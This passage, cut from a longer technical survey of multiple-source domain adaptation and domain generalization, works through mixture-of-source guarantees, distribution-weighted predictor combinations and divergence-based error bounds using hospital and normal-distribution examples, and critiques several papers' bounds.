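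The hull of the distributions differs from the hull of the data points. If every patient at one hospital has a test score of 0 and every patient at another has a score of 1, then every mixture of the two hospitals contains only zeros and ones. A hospital whose patients all score 0.5 is therefore outside the hull of the distributions, even though 0.5 lies between the two scores. Similarly, the normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1 is outside the hull of the normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. The only mixture of those two with mean 0.5 weights them equally, and its variance is 1.25 because the distance between the means adds to the spread.

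*Moment Alignment* (2025) assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources and asserts that this "generally holds". It argues that mixtures of sufficiently many normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. That is true if one can choose the means and variances of the components freely, but the sources in a given problem are fixed. For example, no mixture of the two bell curves above has a mean of 3.

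The assumption is more plausible when the target consists of the source groups. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser for a population made up of several groups of speakers. Another of its examples is reviews of electronics in general, where the sources are reviews of TVs, laptops and CD players. Even then, a shop that also sells cameras would have some reviews that belong to none of the sources.

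### The mixture identity

Let the target be the mixture with weights w, and let L be the loss. Then

R_T(h) = Σ_{x,y} D_w(x, y)·L(h(x), y)
= Σ_i w_i · Σ_{x,y} D_i(x, y)·L(h(x), y)
= Σ_i w_i·R_i(h)
≤ max_i R_i(h).

The second line only changes the order of summation, and the last step holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. The argument works for every predictor and every loss function, however different the sources are.

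Suppose a model has error rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8% at five hospitals. Its average error is 4%, but without knowing more about the mixture weights, the team can guarantee only that the error is at most 8% across the hull, because the new hospital's patients might all resemble those of the fifth. If the team knew that no source accounts for more than half of the target, the worst case would be an equal mix of the fourth and fifth hospitals, with an error of 6%.

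The error on the pooled records can be lower still. If the fifth hospital supplied only 4% of the records and the others 24% each, the pooled error would be 3.2%. That figure depends on how many records each hospital supplied, which may be unrelated to the next hospital.

The guarantee also depends on how precisely the team has estimated each hospital's error rate. The bound for finite classes has to hold at all five hospitals at once, so log(2/δ) becomes log(10/δ). With 1,000 candidate predictors, 10,000 records from each hospital and 95% confidence, the allowance is 2.5 percentage points. If the error on the fifth hospital's records is 8%, the guaranteed maximum is 10.5%. If that hospital supplied only 500 records, its allowance would be 11 points and the guaranteed maximum 19%, no matter how many records the other four sent.

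### Mixtures of inputs and mixtures of labels

The identity requires the target to be a mixture of the sources' joint distributions of inputs and labels, not just of their input distributions. At the hospital that reverses every diagnosis, the image distribution is in the hull, but a model that does well on the source is almost always wrong.

The sources themselves may disagree about labels. Suppose a certain image is equally common at hospitals A and B, but it leads to a diagnosis of pneumonia in 20% of cases at A and 80% at B. A model that answers "healthy" for this image is wrong on it 20% of the time at A, 80% at B and 50% in an equal mixture of the two, as the identity requires. The mixture's own labelling rule is

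f_w(x) = Σ_i w_i·D_i(x)·f_i(x) / Σ_j w_j·D_j(x),

where D_i(x) is the probability of input x at source i. The mixture can therefore have a rule that no source uses. At a third hospital with the same images, where doctors diagnose pneumonia every time they see this one, the model would always be wrong on it. That hospital's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs, but its labelled records are not a mixture of theirs.

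If all the sources and the target share one labelling rule f, then f_w = f, and any mixture of the sources' inputs is also a mixture of their labelled records. Hoffman and colleagues consider a shared rule reasonable for many tasks, since a picture of a dog shows a dog whichever collection it comes from. The assumption is less safe for diagnoses, because centres may use different criteria.

Two recent methods make different assumptions about the labels. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (2024) assumes that the target is close to a mixture of the sources' joint distributions. Because it only has to be close, some patients may belong to no source. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) mixes only the sources' labelling rules, with the same weights for every input. It estimates the target's input distribution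 separately, which requires unlabelled target data, so that distribution need not be a mixture of the sources' input distributions.

### Training for the worst source

Each source is itself a mixture, with weight 1 on that source and 0 on the rest. The highest risk over the hull is therefore exactly the highest source risk, and a team that minimises the one also minimises the other:

min over h of max over mixtures w of R_w(h) = min over h of max_i R_i(h).

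Source-risk minimisation and worst-source minimisation can prefer different models:

| Model | Error at the five hospitals | Average | Guarantee over the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Second | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% | 5.2% | 6% |

With equal numbers of records, source-risk minimisation selects the first model, which is better if the next hospital resembles the average one, while worst-source minimisation selects the second.

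Researchers call this objective "group distributionally robust optimisation" in work on robustness and "agnostic federated learning" when the data stay with separate institutions. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) treats both as cases of multi-distribution learning.

Worst-source minimisation has a weakness when some sources are noisier than others. If a random 20% of the fifth hospital's labels are wrong, no model can have less than 20% error there. A model with 3% error at the other hospitals is then no better under this objective than one with 19%. Subtracting the lowest achievable risk at each source from the model's risk there avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only the excess error.

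*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) explains that most algorithms for the general case treat the problem as a game in which a learner picks a predictor and an adversary picks the mixture on which it will be judged. In a typical version, the adversary starts with equal weights and the learner trains on that mixture. The adversary then multiplies each hospital's weight by an amount that grows with the current error there, and rescales the weights to sum to 100%. For the model with errors of 2% to 8%, a multiplier of exp(10 × error) raises the fifth hospital's weight from 20% to 29% and lowers the first's to 16%. The learner trains on the new mixture, and the process repeats.

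The final result is usually a predictor drawn at random from all the rounds, with a new draw for each patient. Randomising can lower the worst-source error. If one predictor has an error of 0% at hospital A and 20% at B, and another has the reverse, either one alone has a worst-source error of 20%, but tossing a coin between them for each patient gives an expected error of 10% at both.

### How many examples does it take?

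The known results concern a learner who wants a worst-source risk within ε of the best that H allows, where H has VC dimension d. Learning each of the k sources separately would take about k·d/ε² examples in total. Zhang and colleagues prove that roughly

(d + k)/ε²

are enough, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. No method can do substantially better, because Haghtalab and colleagues had already proved a matching lower limit in 2022. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) had posed the question as an open problem, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same answer at about the same time as Zhang and colleagues.

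Joint learning needs far fewer examples than separate learning when there are many sources. For the review classifiers with VC dimension 1,601, 100 sources and ε = 0.05, the formulas give about 64 million examples for separate learning and 680,000 for joint learning. The ratio is more informative than either number because both leave out the constants.

The result has two conditions that matter in practice. The learner must be able to choose which source to sample next during training, because nobody knows beforehand which hospitals will be difficult. A team with a fixed set of records can't go back to a difficult hospital for more. The learner must also be allowed to return a randomized predictor. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that must return one fixed member of H may need at least about k·d/ε² examples, which removes the saving.

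When some predictor in H makes no errors at any source, the cost falls to about (d + k)/ε. One might hope for something similar when labels contain a moderate amount of random noise, because for a single source such noise changes the cost only by a constant factor. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that this hope fails for several sources. With a noise rate of 25% and one classifier that is best everywhere, the cost is at least of the order of

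d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε).

The second term counts the examples needed to check the result at every source. Distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples, or d/ε if the learner instead learns that source from scratch. For d = 1,601, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.16 million examples, compared with 170,000 from (d + k)/ε.

### Combining predictors when the data cannot be pooled

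Worst-source training needs labelled data from all the sources, but hospitals may be unable to share their records, even if they are willing to share trained models. The mixture identity is of little use for any one of these models, because a model trained at one hospital may do badly at another, which makes its worst-source risk high.

*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) studies how to combine the models. For each source i, the team has a predictor h_i with expected loss at most ε on that source, and the input distribution D_i, estimated from unlabelled data. All the sources and the target share a non-random labelling rule f, and the target is a mixture of the sources with weights w. The loss is convex in the prediction, as the absolute loss is, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. If the team reads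 predictions between 0 and 1 as the probability of answering "ill", the expected absolute loss is the error rate.

The obvious approach is a linear combination, which gives each model a fixed share of the vote. It can fail completely. Let there be only two possible inputs, a and b, with f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 0. The first source always produces a, and its predictor always answers 1. The second always produces b, and its predictor always answers 0. Both predictors are perfect on their own sources. A linear combination with weight z on the first predictor answers z for both inputs. On the equal mixture its expected absolute loss is

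½·(1 − z) + ½·z = ½,

whatever z is. Hoffman and colleagues extend the example to other losses. With the squared loss, no linear combination gets below ¼. With the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, and k perfect predictors, every linear combination has a loss of at least log k on some mixture. For five sources this is 1.61, the loss from assigning the correct label a probability of one fifth.

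The solution is to let the shares depend on the input. The distribution-weighted rule with parameters z is

h_z(x) = Σ_i [ z_i·D_i(x) / Σ_j z_j·D_j(x) ] · h_i(x).

The term in square brackets is the probability that an input x drawn from the mixture with weights z came from source i. If a kind of image makes up 3% of the images at one hospital and 1% at another, and z weights the two hospitals equally, the first hospital's model gets three quarters of the weight on those images. In the two-point example, the rule uses the first predictor on a and the second on b, so it makes no errors.

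If the team knows the target's weights and sets z = w, the loss on the target is at most ε. The denominator of the rule is then D_T(x), the probability of x at the target, and the proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, R_T(h_w) = Σ_x D_T(x)·L( Σ_i [w_i·D_i(x)/D_T(x)]·h_i(x), f(x) ).
2. By convexity, this is at most Σ_x D_T(x)·Σ_i [w_i·D_i(x)/D_T(x)]·L(h_i(x), f(x)).
3. D_T(x) cancels, which leaves Σ_i w_i·R_i(h_i). This is an average of numbers no larger than ε.

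Each predictor's loss now counts only on its own source, which is the only place where the team has any assurance about it.

### Unknown weights

If the team doesn't know w, it could set all the z_i equal. Mansour and colleagues state without proof that the loss on any mixture is then at most kε. The proof is short. No weight w_i exceeds 1, so D_T(x) is at most Σ_j D_j(x), the denominator of the equal-weight rule. The same steps then bound the loss on the mixture by Σ_i R_i(h_i), which is at most kε.

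Equal weights can really cost this much. Mansour and colleagues give 2ε − ε² as a possible loss for two sources, and the following example reaches it with ε = 10%:

| Type of patient | Share at A | Share at B | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 10% | right | wrong |
| b | 10% | 0% | wrong | right |
| c | 0% | 90% | right | right |

Each model has 10% error at its own hospital. Suppose the target is identical to A. Only A sees patients of type b, so the rule follows A's model on them and is always wrong, which adds 10 percentage points of error. On type a, B's model gets a tenth of the vote and is wrong, which adds a tenth of 90%, or 9 points, for a total error of 19%.

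Unequal weights fix this. With z = 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, B's model gets about 0.1% of the vote on type a, and the loss at A falls to 10.1%. The loss at B is close to zero. Despite its small weight, B's model still determines the prediction on type c by itself, because A has no type c patients. The rule therefore has a loss of at most 10.1% on every mixture of A and B.

The main theorem of Mansour and colleagues is that suitable weights always exist. For any δ > 0, some single rule has loss at most ε + δ on every mixture of the sources. A simpler argument gives a weaker result. For any mixture that an adversary might announce, the learner has a reply with loss at most ε, namely the rule with matching weights. The theory of zero-sum games then implies that some average of several rules is good against every mixture. Getting down to one rule takes a fixed-point argument:

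1. Add a small amount of the uniform distribution, of size η, to the rule's denominator, and an equal share of it to each numerator. The risks R_i(h_z) then change continuously with z, even where all the weighted probabilities would otherwise be zero.
2. Choose a small η′ > 0 and define new weights φ(z)_i = (z_i·R_i(h_z) + η′/k) / (Σ_j z_j·R_j(h_z) + η′). They are again positive and sum to 1. Apart from the small correction, a source gains weight if its risk is above the weighted average.
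3. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded convex set to itself leaves some point where it is. So there are weights z with φ(z) = z.
4. Write γ for the weighted average Σ_j z_j·R_j(h_z). Dividing the equation φ(z)_i = z_i by z_i gives R_i(h_z) = γ + η′ − η′/(k·z_i), which is at most γ + η′. No source risk is noticeably above the average.
5. By the mixture identity, γ is the risk of h_z on the mixture whose weights are also z. The rule and the mixture match, so the short proof above applies, and γ is at most ε + ηM, where M is the largest possible loss.
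6. Every source risk is therefore at most ε + ηM + η′. By the mixture identity again, so is the risk on every mixture. Choosing η and η′ small enough gives ε + δ.

Mansour and colleagues point out that the argument up to step 4 also works for linear combinations. In the two-point example, z = ½ gives both sources the same risk, but that risk is ½. The shares' dependence on the input matters only in step 5.

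The later papers describe the final rule as having essentially the same loss on every source. But by step 4, a source with a very small z_i can have a risk well below γ. Hospital B in the example is such a source.

### The 3ε result

The fixed-point weights depend on the risks R_i(h_z), and therefore on the true labels, so a team with only the models and the unlabelled data can't compute them. The team knows only that f is "consistent", meaning that each h_i has loss at most ε on source i when f supplies the labels. Many other functions may also be consistent.

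If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, any two consistent functions f and g differ by at most 2ε on every mixture, because the rule h_w with matching weights is within ε of both. The team can then choose the weights as if g were the true labelling rule. The resulting predictor has loss at most ε + δ against g, and so at most 3ε + δ against f. If each model has 4% error on its own source, the guaranteed maximum error is about 12% without any labels, compared with about 4% if the team can find the weights for the true rule. Mansour and colleagues could not prove a bound better than 3ε for this case.

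### Finding the weights

The 2008 paper proves that good weights exist but gives no way to find them. In its experiments on product reviews, the weighted rule did better than linear combinations, but it used the target's true weights.

Hoffman and colleagues supplied the first algorithm, ten years later. It searches for the z that minimises

max_i R_i(h_z) − Σ_j z_j·R_j(h_z),

the gap between the worst source risk and the weighted average. The gap is never negative, and the fixed-point argument shows that it can be made as small as desired. For the squared and cross-entropy losses, each difference R_i(h_z) − Σ_j z_j·R_j(h_z) is one convex function of z minus another. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation and solves the convex problem that remains. It might stop at a solution that is only locally best, but the team can check this, because a gap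 near zero proves that the solution is globally best.

In tests on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, the method used 200 labelled images from each collection to find the weights. Its accuracy, averaged over the individual collections and their combinations, was 94.7%, compared with 84.0% when every model had an equal vote and 94.6% for a network trained on the pooled data. Every target was constructed as a mixture of the sources, so the results support the method but not the assumption that new populations are mixtures.

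Hoffman and colleagues also drop the assumption of a shared labelling rule. They replace D_i(x) in the combined rule with the joint probability D_i(x, y), and the short proof then works for any mixture of labelled records. However, the scores for the possible labels may no longer sum to 1. Suppose two hospitals have the same images and opposite labels, and each has a perfect model. The combined rule gives both labels a score of almost 1 on every image, so its cross-entropy loss is nearly zero at both hospitals, but it does not help anyone choose a diagnosis. When Hoffman and colleagues require the scores to sum to 1, they either assume a shared labelling rule again or add a term for the differences between the rules.

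It is also hard to estimate D_i(x), the probability of a particular X-ray under source i. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by training a classifier to predict which source an input came from. Let Q(i|x) be the probability of source i given x when all the sources supply equally many inputs. By Bayes' theorem, D_i(x) is Q(i|x) times a factor that is the same for every source. That factor cancels in the rule, so Q(i|x) can replace D_i(x).

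The classifier version raised the average accuracy on the digits from 94.7% to 95.4%, but it used 1,000 labelled images from each collection to find the weights, while the earlier result used 200. It still did better in a separate comparison with equal sample sizes. Its guarantee for finite samples also improves on the older method's, but both are loose. For five sources and ε = 0.04, with a maximum loss of 1, the new bound is at least kε = 0.20 and the old one at least ε^¼ = 0.45, even with every other factor at its best possible value.

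### Choosing among models and combining generative models

More recent work applies the same ideas to collections of specialised AI models. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, send each input to one model instead of averaging several, which avoids running them all. The full version, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025), bounds the method's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best choice. On any mixture, the regret is at most a weighted average of the best regrets at the sources, plus a term that shrinks as the source data grow.

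*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) studies models that generate text or other data. A "gate" combines fixed expert models into a single probability distribution over x, using weights that depend on x. The gate is meant to keep the relative entropy (the expected logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's) small for every mixture of the experts' domains. The paper uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, to prove that a gate with a certain guarantee exists.

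The guarantee for generative models is weaker than the one for predictors. Suppose five domains never produce the same text, and each expert is within ε of its own domain. The bound is ε for an equal mixture of the domains, but ε + log 5 for a single domain. No gate can avoid a loss of this size, because a generative model has to divide a total probability of 1 among the five domains. At least one domain receives a fifth or less, and the relative entropy there is at least log 5. Cortes and colleagues describe the gate as robust to any mixture, which is true only if the bound includes the extra log 5. Predictors avoid this limit because they are given x and don't have to predict how often each domain will occur.

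## How does the guarantee weaken as the target leaves the hull?

A new hospital's patients will rarely be an exact mixture of the source hospitals' patients, but they may be close to one. For any mixture D_w of the sources, we can split the target risk into two parts:

R_T(h) = Σ_i w_i·R_i(h) + [R_T(h) − R_w(h)].

The first part is the risk on the mixture, which the mixture identity turns into an average of source errors. The bracket is the cost of the difference between the target and that mixture. With 0-1 loss, it is a difference between two probabilities of the same event, a wrong answer, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two populations of labelled records:

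R_T(h) ≤ Σ_i w_i·R_i(h) + TV(T, D_w).

This holds for all weights w, so the best bound comes from the weights with the smallest total.

In the earlier example, 20% and 60% of patients at the two source hospitals are 60 or over, and the share at the hospital outside their hull is 70%. The nearest mixture is the second source by itself, at a distance of 0.1. A model with 4% error at the second source has at most 14% error at the new hospital. If the new hospital's share were 65%, the limit would be 9%, and at 60% it would be 4%. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, with the error limit rising by one percentage point for each 0.01 of distance from the nearest mixture.

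### A target between two sources

Suppose test scores at two source hospitals and a target hospital follow normal distributions with variance 1. The means are 0 and 4 at the sources and 2 at the target. At all three, a patient is ill if the score is at least 2. A classifier with a learned threshold of 1.5 misclassifies patients who score between 1.5 and 2. Its error is 4.4% at the first source and 1.7% at the second, for an average of 3.0%, but 19.1% at the target.

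The target's mean is halfway between the sources' means, but the target is far from every mixture of them. By symmetry, the nearest mixture is the equal one, which has two peaks and a dip at 2, where the target has its only peak. Scores between 0.66 and 3.34 make up 82% of the target but only 26% of the mixture. The difference between the unrounded shares is 0.57, which is the total variation distance between the target and the mixture. The bound is therefore 0.03 + 0.57 = 0.60, about three times the true error.

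Sources closer to the target would lower the bound and make more of the mistake visible in the source records. With means of 1 and 3, the average source error is 12.1%, because both sources now have many patients near the threshold. The distance to the nearest mixture falls to 0.21, and the bound falls to 0.33.

### Distance to each source or to the mixture

Ben-David and colleagues prove two bounds for several sources, using the discrepancy in place of total variation. Both concern the predictor ĥ in H with the lowest weighted training error for fixed weights w, and compare it with h*_T, the best predictor in H for the target. Without the sampling terms, they are

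Theorem 4: R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h*_T) + 2·Σ_i w_i·[λ_i + disc(D_i, T)],

Theorem 5: R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h*_T) + 2·[λ_w + disc(D_w, T)].

Here λ_i is the joint error for source i and the target, and λ_w is the joint error for the mixture and the target. The factor of 2 arises because the proof uses the bracketed quantity twice, once for ĥ and once for h*_T. The target error of ĥ exceeds its mixture error by at most the bracketed quantity. Because ĥ minimises mixture error, its mixture error is no larger than that of h*_T. The mixture error of h*_T exceeds its target error by at most the bracketed quantity.

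Theorem 5 can be much stronger than Theorem 4. Suppose scores are uniform on [0, 0.5] at one source, on [0.5, 1] at the other and on [0, 1] at the target, and 0.5 is the correct threshold everywhere. The interval from 0 to 0.5 contains all of the first source's patients but only half of the target's, so that source has a discrepancy of 0.5 from the target, as does the second source. With equal weights, Theorem 4 guarantees only that ĥ's error rate is at most 1 above the best possible, which is true of any classifier. Theorem 5 guarantees that ĥ has no excess error, because the equal mixture of the sources is exactly the target.

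The joint errors favour Theorem 4, because it lets each source share a different good predictor with the target. Suppose every patient at the target is ill and scores above 0.9. At both sources, 90% of patients score above 0.9, with the same distribution of scores as at the target, and the other 10% have scores uniform on [0, 0.9]. The correct threshold is 0.2 at one source and 0.8 at the other. Each threshold makes no errors at its own source or at the target, so both λ_i are 0. But every threshold is wrong for at least 3.3% of an equal mixture of the sources, so λ_w is 0.033. All the discrepancies are 0.1, so Theorem 4 allows an excess of 0.20 and Theorem 5 an excess of 0.27.

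The weights also affect the sampling term. If source i supplies a fraction β_i of the records, both theorems multiply that term by √(Σ_i w_i²/β_i), which is smallest when the weights match those fractions. Suppose one hospital supplies 90% of the records and another 10%, but the target resembles an equal mixture. Equal weights bring the training population closer to the target, but they make the sampling term 1.67 times as large as it would be with matching weights, as if the team had only 36% of its records. The team needs at least unlabelled target data to judge whether equal weights are worthwhile. Ben-David and colleagues left methods for choosing the weights to future work.

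For the normal distributions, the discrepancy is no smaller than the total variation. The target density exceeds the mixture density on a single interval, and classifiers with thresholds 0.66 and 3.34 disagree exactly on that interval, so both distances are 0.57. Fixing one of the two thresholds at the learned value reduces the distance to 0.44 and the bound to 0.47.

### Rényi divergence

The bounds so far add a distance to the source error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, multiply the two instead. For a distribution Q and an order α greater than 1, the exponentiated Rényi divergence is

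d_α(T‖Q) = [ Σ_x T(x)^α / Q(x)^(α−1) ]^(1/(α−1)).

For α = 2, this quantity is the average of the ratio T(x)/Q(x) over target inputs. As α grows, the quantity approaches the largest value of that ratio. The quantity is 1 when T and Q are equal and greater than 1 otherwise.

Suppose T and Q share a labelling rule and the loss is never more than M. Their lemma is that, for every predictor h,

R_T(h) ≤ [d_α(T‖Q)·R_Q(h)]^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α).

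Write ℓ(x) for the loss of h on input x. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the target risk as Σ_x [T(x)/Q(x)^((α−1)/α)] · [Q(x)^((α−1)/α)·ℓ(x)], where the powers of Q(x) cancel.
2. Hölder's inequality states that Σ a·b ≤ (Σ a^α)^(1/α) · (Σ b^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α) for non-negative numbers. Applied to the two brackets, it gives d_α(T‖Q)^((α−1)/α) times [E_Q ℓ^(α/(α−1))]^((α−1)/α).
3. Since ℓ is at most M, ℓ^(α/(α−1)) is at most ℓ·M^(1/(α−1)). Substituting this into the second factor gives the lemma.

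With 0-1 loss and order 2, the bound on the target error is √(d₂·R_Q(h)). If the source error R_Q(h) is 0.01 and the divergence d₂ is 4, the target error is at most √0.04 = 0.20.

Mansour and colleagues also prove that this bound is nearly the best possible. Suppose h is wrong on a region that has probability 0.01 under Q. A target that makes every input in the region 17.3 times as common, and all other inputs correspondingly rarer, has an error of 0.173. Its divergence is 3.69, within the limit of 4. Making the region more common until the divergence reaches 4 raises the target error to 0.182, the exact worst case. All the sources in this argument are identical and have the same predictor, so no method of combining their predictors could avoid this error.

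Order 2 has a defect close to the hull. If the target is exactly the mixture, the divergence is 1, but the bound is √0.01 = 0.10 when the error is actually 0.01. For 0-1 loss, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a sharper result:

R_T(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + √( (d₂ − 1)·R_Q(h)·(1 − R_Q(h)) ).

This gives 0.182 in the example and reduces to R_Q(h) when the divergence is 1. Letting α grow without limit also avoids the defect, and the bound becomes d_∞·R_Q(h). If no kind of patient is more than d_∞ times as common at the target as under Q, each kind of mistake can be at most d_∞ times as common too. At the hospital where 70% of patients are 60 or over, older patients are 7/6 times as common as at the second source, and younger ones are rarer. An error of 4% can rise to at most 4.7% there, compared with 14% under the total variation bound.

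The multiplicative bound is also close to the true error on the normal distributions. The largest ratio of the target to the equal mixture is e² = 7.39, at a score of 2, so the target error is at most 7.39 × 3.0% = 22%. The true error is 19.1%, and the order-2 bound is 34%. The multiplicative bound also depends on the mixture's error, so the nearest mixture isn't necessarily the best choice. Weights of 27% and 73% give a mixture that is further from the target but has a lower error, which reduces the bound from 22% to 20%.

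Mansour and colleagues use the lemma to extend their guarantee for distribution-weighted rules to targets outside the hull. Suppose a rule's loss is at most just over 4% on every mixture. If no input is more than 1.5 times as common in the target as in one particular mixture, the rule's loss on the target is at most just over 6%. The rule doesn't depend on the target, although the bound on its loss does.

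### Inputs that no source produces

If one patient in a thousand at the new hospital has a kind of image that never occurs at any source, the ratio T(x)/Q(x) has a zero denominator for those images. The Rényi divergence is then infinite for every order above 1, and the lemma gives no limit. A simple fix is to count all the new images as errors and apply the bound to the rest, which adds only 0.1 percentage points to the bound here. But this doesn't help if most of the target's inputs are new.

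The discrepancy may remain small even then. In the earlier example, only the source images have a mark in one corner and no predictor in H uses it, so the Rényi divergence is infinite but the discrepancy is 0. Ben-David and colleagues explain that new inputs increase the discrepancy only where predictors in H disagree. The discrepancy bound is still small only if the joint error is also small.

The Wasserstein distance handles new inputs by considering how far they are from familiar ones. It is the smallest average distance over which probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove that

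R_T(h) ≤ Σ_i w_i·R_i(h) + L·W₁(T, D_w)

for any weights w, where the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The proof uses a standard duality theorem, which bounds the change in the average of such a function by L times the distance, and then the mixture identity.

Suppose source scores are multiples of 0.1, and a new device adds 0.01 to every score without changing anyone's diagnosis. The two populations have no score in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the Rényi divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L = 5, the risk rises by at most 0.05. This bound requires a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss, which has no finite L because it jumps at the threshold.

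### The bound with two distances

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, wrote a bound specifically for domain generalization. Let γ be the discrepancy between the target and the nearest mixture, and let ε be the largest discrepancy between any two sources. Their lemma is that no two mixtures in the hull have a discrepancy greater than ε. To see why, take two mixtures with weights w and v. For any region A,

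D_w(A) − D_v(A) = Σ_i Σ_j w_i·v_j·[D_i(A) − D_j(A)].

This is a weighted average of differences between pairs of sources. If A is a region where two predictors in H disagree, each difference is at most ε in absolute value, so their average is too.

If all populations share a labelling rule that belongs to H, Theorem 1 of Albuquerque and colleagues becomes

R_T(h) ≤ Σ_i w_i·R_i(h) + γ + ε,

where w are the weights of the nearest mixture. The paper measures both distances on a scale twice as large, which makes the printed bound looser still.

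The ε is unnecessary. The proof first treats the nearest mixture as a single source, which gives the risk on the mixture plus γ. The risk on the mixture equals Σ_i w_i·R_i(h) by the mixture identity, so the proof could stop there. Instead, it replaces the distance from the mixture with distances from the separate sources, which adds ε, and ε can be large. If the target is an equal mixture of the normal distributions with means 0 and 4, the error is exactly 3.0% and γ is 0. But ε is 0.95, so the paper's corollary for targets inside the hull only limits the error to 98%.

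For the original target with mean 2, the bounds are:

| Bound | Limit on target error |
|---|---|
| Average source error + total variation | 0.60 |
| Average source error + discrepancy γ | 0.60 |
| Average source error + discrepancy with the learned threshold fixed | 0.47 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.34 |
| Rényi, largest ratio | 0.22 |
| Average source error + γ + ε | 1.55 |
| True target error | 0.19 |

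A team usually knows the error on its pooled records, but the hospitals' shares of those records may differ from the weights of the mixture nearest the target. The bound then needs an extra term. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) restate the theorem for this case in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*. For any fixed weights v, the target risk is at most Σ_i v_i·R_i(h) + γ + ε plus a weighted average of joint errors. Their proof applies the classical bound to each source separately, then uses the triangle inequality to show that each source's distance from the target is at most γ + ε.

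Even here, the team can do better if it has labelled records from every source, since

R_T(h) ≤ max_i R_i(h) + γ

under the same assumption about labels. This needs neither the weights nor ε, and it is never worse than the pooled error plus γ + ε, because the errors of one predictor at two sources cannot differ by more than their discrepancy. Take the model with errors of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8% at five hospitals and a pooled error of 3.2%. The difference between the best and worst hospitals means that ε is at least 6 percentage points. The pooled bound is therefore at least 9.2% + γ, compared with 8% + γ.

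The case for ε is that it may help with training by leading a model to represent inputs so that the sources are hard to tell apart. Albuquerque and colleagues designed their method to do this. Sicilia and colleagues point out that the classical bound does not justify this approach, because it includes the distance between source and target but not the distances between sources.

Later work still uses the hull. *MADG* (Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the bound for classifiers that output confidence scores, and keeps both γ and ε. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) applies a hull bound to recognizing radio transmitters with receivers absent from the training data.

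Albuquerque et al. and Dayal et al. both recommend diverse sources because a larger hull is more likely to contain the target. Adding a source can never increase γ, but it can never reduce ε either, so the bound with both terms may not reflect the benefit. If the team adds a third source identical to the target with mean 2, γ falls from 0.57 to 0. The bound without ε is then 19.1%, which is exact. The bound with ε is 0.19 + 0.95 = 1.14, which is still vacuous.

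### Distances that include the labels

For the hospital that reverses every diagnosis, every distance between the input distributions is 0, so a bound without a joint-error term must use a distance between the distributions of labelled records. The total variation distance between those distributions is 1 here. In general, it is at most the total variation distance between the input distributions plus E_T|f_w − f_T|, the average absolute difference between the mixture's labelling rule and the target's over the target's inputs.

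The theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues has a similar label term, but it averages the sources' labeling rules with the same weights for every input. The mixture's own rule gives a source more weight on inputs that are more common in that source. If the sources have different rules, dropping ε is safe only when the label term uses the mixture's own rule.

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the hull bound to joint distributions of inputs and labels, aiming to account for label shift as well as changes in the inputs. The bound splits the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of sources into a part for inputs and a part for labels given inputs, and splits the distances between sources the same way. It also keeps a joint error λ.

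The paper's definitions prevent it from achieving this aim. It measures disagreement by comparing y·h(x) with y·h′(x), where the label y is −1 or +1. These products differ exactly when h(x) and h′(x) differ, so the labels cancel and both terms for differences in labelling are always 0. At the hospital with reversed diagnoses, the whole change still appears in λ, which is 1. The theorem also adds a penalty for examples near the decision boundary, although the source risk already counts every error among them. The upper bound is valid, but the team learns no more about label changes from it than from the classical one.

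Yeom and colleagues divide joint distributions differently, into the frequency of each class and the appearance of its members. Let π_T(c) and π_w(c) be the shares of class c in the target and in the mixture, and let R_w,c(h) be the error on that class in the mixture. Their bound adds two terms to the mixture risk. The first is

Σ_c |π_T(c) − π_w(c)|·R_w,c(h),

and the second is L times the average Wasserstein distance between the target's and the mixture's versions of each class.

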